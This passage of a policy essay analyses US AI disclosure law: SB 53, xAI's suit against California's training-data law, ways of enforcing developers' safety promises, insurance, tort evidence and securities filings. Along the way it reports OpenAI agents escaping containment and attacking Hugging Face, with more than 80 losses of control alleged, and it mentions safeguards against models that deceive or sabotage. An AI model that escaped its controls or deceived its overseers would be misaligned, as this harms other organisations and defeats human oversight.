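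The Court limited this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The lenient test didn't apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was plainly controversial. The Court found that the law probably violated the First Amendment, but said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

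*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the closest precedent for AI disclosure laws. A California law made large social media companies report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that the reports would make companies express views on contested political questions and were probably not commercial speech. It applied strict scrutiny and concluded that this part of the law would probably fail, even though the state argued that it was only asking for transparency.

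### xAI and California's training-data law

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law is separate from SB 53. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the summary's 12 topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

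xAI sued in December 2025. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company says the law takes its property, compels it to speak and is too vague to follow. In a later brief, it added that even a partial list of sources could tip off rivals about what data to collect. California replies that the law asks only for general facts that help people compare products, and that xAI hasn't identified a single trade secret it would have to reveal.

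Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. He accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own too general and abstract, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. He also rejected the vagueness claim, partly because xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint, according to Fisher Phillips.

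xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for California might not settle the constitutional questions.

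Mondaq notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without suing. This suggests that companies can comply without revealing important secrets, though perhaps only because they can say so little. OpenAI's summary names broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users, and covers its systems together. Goodwin (2026) observes that neither the law nor any guidance specifies how much detail a summary needs. If the state required more detail, the summaries would be more useful to readers, but xAI would have a stronger claim that it was losing trade secrets.

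xAI's argument about property may be stronger for older models. The law reaches back to systems released since January 2022, more than two years before it passed, and Mondaq points out that their developers had no notice of the duty when they built them. Under *Monsanto*, what a company could reasonably expect at the time matters a great deal.

### Why a safety framework is a different case

A training-data summary describes what went into a product, while a safety framework describes how a company assesses and manages risk. Requirements to disclose them are therefore open to different legal challenges.

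| | Training-data summary (AB 2013) | Safety framework (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of public generative AI systems, whatever their size | Large frontier developers |
| Mostly fact or judgment? | Fact | Judgment |
| Redaction of trade secrets | No provision | Allowed |
| Main readers | Customers, copyright owners | Legislators, researchers, the public |
| Stronger objection | Taking of property | Compelled speech |

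A claim that SB 53 takes property looks weak, because a company can describe its danger thresholds without revealing its training methods and can redact any secrets that remain. The objection that it compels speech is harder to dismiss. SB 53 makes a company explain which capabilities could contribute to a catastrophe and how it would respond, and people disagree about how likely such catastrophes are. Even a developer that considers them wholly unrealistic would have to write about them. Perault's short factual label would avoid this problem.

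SB 53 also fits the commercial-speech cases less well because it mainly benefits people who aren't the developer's customers. The disclosure required of Zauderer, a lawyer, helped potential clients decide whether to hire him. A report about the risk of a biological attack is meant for voters and officials, most of whom aren't deciding whether to buy anything. The economic argument that catastrophic risk is largely an externality therefore makes mandatory disclosure harder to defend legally.

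California would still have good answers. Each company sets its own thresholds and can state its own doubts. The framework is about the company's own product, unlike the notice in *NIFLA*, and disclosures about physical danger are much closer to ordinary safety warnings than disclosures about hate speech are. Requirements to disclose basic facts and report incidents should be even easier to defend, since they mostly cover what a product is or what happened. The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are probably the part of the law most vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge.

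Training-data rules also give copyright owners information they can use to sue, a problem that safety frameworks mostly avoid. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (April 2026) reported on a federal bill that would have the FTC write disclosure rules covering how the largest models are trained. The bill's lead Democratic sponsor, Don Beyer, said that companies shouldn't have to give away their "secret sauce". But Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that reprinted Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal, thought the bill was more about creating new routes to litigation than about transparency. A market-oriented analyst can therefore support publishing safety frameworks and oppose publishing training data.

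The Ninth Circuit's decision could affect both duties. If the court accepts xAI's argument that strict scrutiny applies even to general facts about datasets, SB 53's requirement to publish risk summaries will be in serious legal danger. If it rules against xAI only because the company described its trade secrets too vaguely, other developers will know to describe theirs more specifically in future challenges.

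## Holding developers to their own published safety promises

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to follow it. A libertarian may find the second requirement easier to accept than the rest of the law. Even the "minimal state" that the philosopher Robert Nozick defended in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) protects people against fraud and enforces contracts. A developer that falsely claims to test its models for dangerous capabilities is like a butcher who sells horse as beef. The state can punish the false claim without deciding which tests are worth running, just as it can punish the butcher without deciding which meat people should eat. This suits Ball, who doubts that officials can choose the right safeguards.

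### One promise under three kinds of law

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model before release for its ability to help someone make a pathogen. The developer then releases a model in March and runs the test in April. Three kinds of law might apply, and each would require different proof.

Consumer law is the oldest route. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC would have to show that a developer's safety promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It wouldn't have to prove the company meant to deceive. For a first offence the FTC usually can't fine a company, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier order about its privacy promises.

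State consumer laws work similarly. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general sue over statements likely to deceive the public, with a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts can count many violations in a single case, and in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. Customers can also sue, but only if they lost money or property because of the deception.

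Consumer law isn't well suited to enforcing the pathogen promise. The promised test mainly protects people who aren't customers, so the developer could argue that the promise didn't affect customers' choices and therefore wasn't material.

Securities fraud is harder to prove. An investor would have to show that the company made a material false statement, that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the investor relied on the statement when trading the company's shares and lost money as a result. The SEC can sue without proving reliance or loss. But if managers honestly planned to run the test in February and the laboratory fell behind, the promise wasn't a lie when they made it. The case would be much stronger if they had falsely told investors in March that the test was finished.

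SB 53 requires the least proof, because the attorney general would only have to show that the company's framework promised a test before release and that the company released the model before running that test. The law separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators narrowed this ban by exempting good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. The exemption covers only statements, so an honest mistake would not excuse the missed test.

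| Route | Who can sue | What they would have to prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | FTC | The promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers and affect their choices | Nobody chose the model because of pathogen tests |
| California consumer law | Attorney general and other public prosecutors; customers who lost money | The promise was likely to deceive the public | The wording was too general to deceive anyone |
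| Securities fraud | SEC; investors who traded and lost money | The company knew the promise was false, or was reckless | It honestly intended to run the test |
| SB 53, breach of framework | Attorney general | The framework required the test before release, and the company didn't run it in time | The framework meant something else |
| SB 53, misleading statement | Attorney general | The company made a materially false statement about the risk or its compliance | The statement was reasonable and in good faith |

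All these claims depend on how the promise is worded. If the company had written that it "aims to assess relevant risks at appropriate stages of development", it could run the test in April, or perhaps not at all, and nobody could easily prove that it had broken its promise.

### More than a ban on lying

SB 53 bans misleading statements and also requires developers to address ten subjects chosen by the legislature. Supporters sometimes present it as merely a rule against fraud, but that describes only the ban. A developer that publishes nothing has not deceived anyone. The US Supreme Court distinguished silence from deception in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), when it held that under the main rule against misleading statements, investors can sue over a half-truth but not over silence alone, even if a regulation required the company to speak.

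The duty to follow the framework also goes beyond a ban on fraud, since a company that made a promise honestly and later changed its mind hasn't lied. It looks more like enforcing a contract, but courts normally enforce a promise because the other side gave something in return, and nobody pays a developer for its safety framework. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a better example of a bargain. OpenAI wanted to restructure without a fight with the state, and the California Attorney General's Office negotiated commitments from the company to prioritise safety and stay in California.

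A law that targeted only fraud would bind only the companies that chose to publish a safety framework. This would reward silence, because a company would risk a penalty for each promise it made and could avoid that risk by publishing nothing. Requiring every company to publish removes that advantage, but the requirement has to be justified by the public's lack of information rather than by the principle that companies shouldn't lie.

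California has combined these duties before. Since 2004, it has required commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy and follow it, while leaving most of the policy's substance to the company. The law gave people written commitments to hold companies to. But privacy policies often say that a company "may" share data with "trusted partners", which is almost impossible to violate.

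### The incentive to promise less

ARI points out that SB 53 lets a big developer publish a framework in which it says, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new version. It must justify any material change, but no official has to find the justification convincing. It has 30 days to publish the justification, so on a literal reading it could weaken a test, release a model the next day and explain itself weeks later.

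Larger penalties would not solve this problem. If keeping a promise would delay a release and cost the company $50 million, the current maximum penalty of $1 million is too small to make the company keep the promise or to deter it from making one. A maximum of $500 million would give the company a strong reason to keep its promises, but an equally strong reason to make fewer of them.

Concern for reputation limits this to some extent, because a framework that openly promised nothing would be embarrassing and business customers might ask about it. Vague promises are safer for the company because they are less noticeable than a refusal to make any.

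ARI prefers a standard like the one in the original RAISE Act, which would have required reasonable safety protocols and banned releases that posed unreasonable risks. That would prevent empty promises, but officials or courts would decide how much safety is enough, so the state would no longer be holding companies only to their own word. Ball made a milder suggestion in his late-2024 Hyperdimensional essay, that the federal AI Safety Institute write voluntary guidelines for safety frameworks and model specifications. Readers could at least see which companies fell short of them. A legislature could also require companies to publish any weakening of their commitments before it takes effect, which would give critics time to object without letting the state decide what companies promise.

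### How OpenAI and Anthropic revised their frameworks

OpenAI issued a second version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks under the framework, saying that other policies would deal with it better. The new version also let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, so OpenAI's safety promises now depended partly on how careful its competitors were, and not only on its own models. OpenAI promised that before making any such adjustment it would confirm that the risks had changed, and that it would announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

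Anthropic made a narrower change in May 2025, eight days before it first applied a stricter set of protections to a model. The new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer required those protections to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights.

The third version of the policy, from February 2026, changed much more. The 2023 original had committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and no longer included a firm commitment to pause alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said some of the strongest safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve without help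 from governments and other developers.

Anthropic made weaker promises about what it would do, but in exchange it promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. A supporter of disclosure might regard that as a reasonable trade, since METR was later able to criticise one of these reports in detail. The trade offered much less to someone who had relied on Anthropic to stop at a dangerous threshold.

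SB 53 was already in force by then, but it had limited power over this change. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the California law, and it describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises outside the document it must legally follow. False statements about those promises could still violate the ban on misleading the public about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

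These revisions show that safety promises can weaken under competitive pressure alone. They don't show that legal enforcement makes companies promise less, because OpenAI's came five months before California enacted SB 53, and Anthropic's reasons concerned competition and government inaction, with legal risk playing no obvious part. A law like SB 53, which enforces whatever a company currently promises, would not have prevented either change.

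Revisions can also strengthen a framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because of its agents' months-long breakout. A law that made frameworks hard to change could delay such improvements, and it would make companies even more reluctant to make specific promises.

### Late and missing reports

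Companies also met some voluntary commitments late. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft that month and said a revised version would follow within three months, but it took six. xAI also released Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish a model card, a shorter kind of system card, until late August.

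Google and OpenAI both promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish reports on significant new models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It explained that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, on the grounds that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

Both explanations rely on the company's freedom to define its own promise. SB 53 takes most of that freedom away. Calling a release experimental would be a much weaker excuse for a late transparency report. GPT-4.1 might still have fallen outside the law, but OpenAI would have needed a figure for its training compute to justify omitting the report.

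This modest benefit may matter most for a developer like xAI, which had shown less interest than its competitors in publishing on time. SB 53 gives such a company a deadline that the state can enforce.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach of SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI had just released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. This rating meant, in effect, that OpenAI thought the model might be capable enough to help cause significant cyber harm.

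The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this classification triggered another promise. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards and had therefore broken its framework.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. Based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, it didn't think the model had that ability. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range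 autonomy.

The dispute is about both the text and the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes a model that can take on long-running tasks while a user steers it. The difference between this and working independently is small, and OpenAI decides where one ends and the other begins. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and didn't think they were ambiguous.

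Even if OpenAI had always intended this interpretation, it published the clarification together with the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the framework before the release. If companies can explain an ambiguous promise when it becomes inconvenient, they have little reason to write clearly.

Courts often interpret an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. If California's courts treated safety frameworks the same way, vague wording would put the developer at risk instead of protecting it. A developer would object that the state shouldn't penalise it for breaking a rule it couldn't have understood, but that objection is weaker when the developer wrote the rule.

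A court may not rule on this question soon. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the state had acted on the complaint or that anyone had paid a penalty under SB 53. An investigation could still be under way, so the lack of public action doesn't clear OpenAI. But it leaves other developers unsure, ten months after the allegation, how precisely they have to follow their own frameworks.

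### California turns to older laws

The attack on Hugging Face was much more serious, but it fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents. OpenAI, which had lobbied against the law, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. According to Constantin, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor such models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information.

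The reporting threshold doesn't determine whether OpenAI followed its framework. A framework must also cover models used internally, so an incident too minor to report could still be evidence that a company broke a promise about containment.

When Bonta sued OpenAI in November, however, the front page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. California alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. The state says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control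 of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the premise of the case. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That may help OpenAI argue that the problem is hard to solve. It is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, since other companies' failures wouldn't make its assurances true.

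Officials elsewhere are also relying on general powers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harms it blames on ChatGPT, and four of its ten counts concern deceptive and unfair practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In early October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports of an FTC investigation into OpenAI and other developers.

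Free-market critics can fairly cite these cases as evidence that states don't need a disclosure mandate to pursue a company for misleading safety claims. But the California case began with an attack that had already become public, and the state says it has struggled to learn more. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A court can order OpenAI to hand over more. The Midas Project, by contrast, was able to make its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex before anyone was hurt, by comparing two published documents.

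## Whether insurers, courts and investors can use the disclosures

An insurer that charged careless developers more would give them a reason to take care, even without a government safety rule. Courts could have the same effect by awarding damages, and investors by refusing to buy a reckless company's shares. Tomei and colleagues argue that standard AI disclosures would strengthen this private pressure, though they don't claim that markets alone can protect society. However, insurers, courts and investors need different information, and legislators did not write the state laws mainly for any of them.

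### How an insurer prices a risk

An underwriter decides whether an insurer should cover a customer, on what terms and at what price. To set the price, the insurer estimates the expected loss, then adds its expenses, a profit and a margin in case the estimate is wrong.

Suppose a developer wants insurance against an accident that would cost $10 billion. The underwriter thinks the yearly chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the expected cost is between $100,000 and $10 million a year. An underwriter who can't narrow that range will probably price near the top, because losing the sale is better than risking the insurer's ruin by charging too little. If the developer's test results and security records showed that the chance was no higher than 1 in 10,000, the top of the range would fall to $1 million. The potential saving of up to $9 million a year gives the developer a good reason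 to run the tests and share the results.

Tomei and colleagues describe how owners of commercial property in areas prone to natural disasters responded to rising premiums by improving their buildings, for example with new roofs. Cyber insurers charge less to applicants with good security and turn away some with poor security.

A developer could get a discount on its insurance without publishing anything, by showing the underwriter its records in private. The insurer would have some reason to trust them, because it can often refuse to pay a customer who lied on the application. So the need to insure a company is a weak reason to make that company publish facts about itself, but a better reason to make other companies publish. An underwriter assessing Anthropic would also want to know how often agents have escaped at OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic can't supply that. A hospital's insurer has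 a similar problem, because it has no contract with the company that built the hospital's AI model.

### Why a better estimate may not be enough

Someone also has to keep $10 billion available to pay a claim. If investors set aside the full amount and want an extra 3 per cent a year for putting it at risk, that costs $300 million a year, 30 times the highest expected loss in the underwriter's first range. Lowering the top of that range by $9 million would barely reduce the total cost.

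Insurers normally avoid this expense by using the same capital to back many unrelated risks. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 business customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million loss in any year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will get more than 20 claims less than once every 500 years on average. Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a flaw that would hit them all at once. If the chance of that is 1 per cent a year, the average annual loss is still $100 million, but in a year when it happens the insurer owes $10 billion. Tomei and colleagues point to this problem when they warn that shared models could spread failures across whole industries.

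A clean record doesn't help much either, because catastrophes are so rare. An underwriter would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident, from that record alone, that a developer's yearly chance of one is below 1 in 10,000. Eight developers together would take more than 3,700 years to build up that record. The underwriter therefore has to rely on other evidence, which may be out of date once the next model is released.

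Insurers can pass some of the largest risks to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Tomei and colleagues think a large AI accident might create a market for AI catastrophe bonds. Some catastrophe bonds pay out when an event meets a measurable definition, so the payment may not match the actual loss. Tomei and colleagues say this happened in 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike security update crashed computers around the world. The legal definition of a critical safety incident might serve as the trigger for an AI bond, but investors would want to check whether it had been met, and California keeps its incident reports confidential.

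### Insurers' exclusions and new policies

Many insurers have so far responded to AI by trying not to cover it. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released forms that let them exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. These policies cover businesses against claims for injury and property damage. The forms define generative AI broadly enough to include almost any model that produces text, images, video or code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article by Big “I”, a trade association for insurance agents. The article includes a prediction that 95 per cent of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately. The insurer Berkley wrote a wider exclusion for any use, deployment or development of AI.

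The prediction of 95 per cent may have been too high. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that insurers were filing more exclusions by July, but that how widely they would use them might not become clear until customers renewed their policies. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the standard exclusion is optional and that a company's cyber or property insurance may still cover some losses. Another law firm, Fenwick, says insurers are generally moving away from policies that covered AI without mentioning it. Insurers now either cover AI explicitly or, more often, exclude it.

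The standard forms for these exclusions took effect in the same month as SB 53, so the exclusions aren't evidence that disclosure laws have failed. They do suggest that underwriters weren't satisfied with what developers were already publishing. A business that can't insure itself against a chatbot's mistakes may also ask the developer for better evidence, or for a promise to cover the claims. Anthropic has given some customers such promises with no upper limit, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

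A few insurers sell cover designed for AI, including Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, and Armilla, a start-up whose policies are backed by Lloyd's of London. Armilla tests a product first, then pays if the product later performs much worse. Applicants for ordinary cyber insurance usually have to answer questions about login security, backups and past attacks. The tests and answers give insurers specific facts about a product or a company's defences. A safety framework that promises "appropriate" security would give an underwriter very little to assess.

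### Safety documents as evidence

Suppose an attacker uses a model to disable a town's water plant, and the town sues the developer for negligence. The town would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the damage.

The developer might have disclosed in its transparency report that the model could find weaknesses in industrial control systems. That would help the town prove that the developer could have foreseen the attack. The developer's framework might also require monitoring accounts for this sort of activity. Courts often let a jury consider a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, though breaking them isn't conclusive. A rival's framework could also help the town show that a safeguard was practical.

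The town could still win if no rival had such a safeguard. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court found the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Published documents would help much less in proving that the developer caused the damage. The attacker might have succeeded without the model or used a competitor's. To show otherwise, the town would need records of the attacker's prompts and the model's outputs. None of the state laws requires a developer to publish such records, so the town would have to get them through the court, if the developer had kept them.

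### Why lawyers prefer vague reports

A future plaintiff could use a specific disclosure such as "our filter misses 3 per cent of dangerous requests", but not a vague one such as "we maintain robust safeguards". Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

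A vague public report won't keep a bad test result out of court, because a plaintiff can usually demand internal documents. A more serious worry is that staff will stop writing down their doubts. But written records can also protect a careful company, because a history of testing and repairs is good evidence that it took reasonable care. How these effects balance out for AI developers is still uncertain.

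One solution is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal consequence if it meets certain conditions. The narrow kind restricts what can be used as evidence. For example, Congress wanted states to identify dangerous roads, but states feared that injured drivers would use the lists to sue them. Congress therefore barred material compiled for this purpose from being used as evidence in lawsuits. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), but held that it did not protect records that another agency had collected for its own purposes, such as a sheriff's accident reports.

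A similar rule for AI could protect a company's report of a near miss while leaving the underlying logs and messages available to the courts. If the protection covered the facts as well, a company could hide an embarrassing discovery by putting it in a report. SB 53 protects incident reports differently. It exempts them from public-records requests, but a plaintiff might still obtain the company's own copy.

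A broader safe harbour protects the company from the lawsuit itself. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would shield AI developers from some claims over errors by doctors, lawyers and other professionals using their products. In return, developers would have to publish model cards and model specifications. This makes some sense when a doctor can read the documents and decide whether to rely on the model. It would make much less sense for the water plant, because the town never chose the model, and a developer that accurately described a dangerous product could owe its victims nothing.

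### What matters to an investor

American securities law requires companies to disclose many kinds of information only if they are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. For an event that may or may not happen, courts weigh its probability against its size. If a developer is worth $1 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would destroy all of that value, the expected loss to shareholders is $100 million a year, or 0.01 per cent of the company's value. Many investors would care more about next quarter's sales. Damage to other people counts towards materiality only if the company bears some of the cost.

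The legal test isn't purely arithmetical, and the Supreme Court has refused to set a numerical threshold. This leaves companies a lot of room to decide what counts. Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, want the SEC to give clearer guidance about which AI risks are material. They also propose that listed companies:

- report material AI incidents on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events between their regular reports;
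- describe their AI strategy, risks and oversight in every annual report.

They would back this up with enforcement against false claims about AI. Their model is a 2023 SEC rule on cyberattacks, which gives a company four business days to report an attack after deciding it is material. They think the rule has made reports faster and easier to compare, partly because of strong enforcement.

Their evidence of a gap is fairly good. They examined more than 7,800 Form 8-K filings about AI and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. They also cite an analysis that found 56 per cent of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their annual reports, and another study that found some of these warnings superficial.

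A market-oriented analyst may like this proposal because it extends an existing system instead of creating a new one. Unlike California's incident reports, its reports would also be public and name the company. But a company would have to report an incident only if shareholders had reason to care. Strauss and colleagues deliberately focus on effects on a company's operations, customers and finances rather than on what a model could do. A dangerous model that had not yet affected any of these could go unreported.

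Private companies would also escape the disclosure requirements. Strauss and colleagues therefore propose reversing parts of the JOBS Act, a 2012 law that made it easier for large companies to raise money without public reporting. Anthropic has since chosen to enter the public reporting system by listing on the stock market in November 2026.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October. Its risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes warnings that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that Anthropic's ability to measure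 how well aligned its models are "may decline". Anthropic also said that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026).

The most informative part concerned a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. One way to meet it is for AI to help double the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. The threshold is met if Anthropic either observes this doubling or expects it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the relevant paragraph.

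| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | In the past, it had failed to notice one until afterwards; it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

In the last version, Anthropic also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The day before, it had published a system card in which it said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold. The two documents are compatible, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed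 only those pages would have missed it.

Securities law may have encouraged this candour. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material false statement or omission in the registration statement without proving that the company intended to mislead them. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay 2026) reported that Anthropic's offering raised $81 billion. A 1 per cent fall in the value of those shares would be $810 million, while SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Companies also have a particular reason to admit that a problem has already occurred, because in 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing misuse of its users' data as a mere possibility when it had already happened. Nobody outside Anthropic knows why it changed the wording on 2 November, but a careful securities lawyer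 would ask for this sort of change.

In the filing, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when. It also redacted material from METR's assessment, including forecasts for future models. Investors therefore could not check the reasoning behind the conclusion that Anthropic disclosed.

### Whose losses investors count

Shareholders may even have welcomed the news about the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that using AI to build better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The same acceleration could therefore endanger the public and raise the company's profits. If the share price rose on such news, a regulator could not infer from the rise whether the danger was acceptable. Mowshowitz also thinks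 that Anthropic played down the danger and treated existential risk only briefly in a long risk section.

Anthropic mostly described the harms as threats to its own business. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that harmful actions by AI systems at other companies could damage the industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. Investors therefore have some reason to care about harm to people outside the company, but only to the extent that lawsuits, new laws or public anger would reduce Anthropic's profits.

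Investors may also see caution as a cost. Anthropic warned that delaying or withholding a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, the company announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Researchers could study how share prices react to such delays. A fall would suggest that investors expected to lose more from slower progress than they would gain from lower risk to the company.

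Investors who own shares in many companies have reason to care about the losses one company causes at the others. Suppose a $200 million precaution would save Anthropic nothing but would prevent an average of $300 million in losses at other listed companies. A fund that owned 1 per cent of every company would pay $2 million of the cost and avoid $3 million of the losses, so it should want the precaution. A fund that owned only Anthropic would oppose it. Even the diversified fund would ignore harm to people and property outside its portfolio.

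An investor might also have trouble changing a developer's behaviour. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company that can choose a majority of the directors. Other shareholders can sell their shares or complain, but they can't outvote the founders. This structure may help Anthropic resist investors who want it to take more risk, but it would equally help it resist those who want less.

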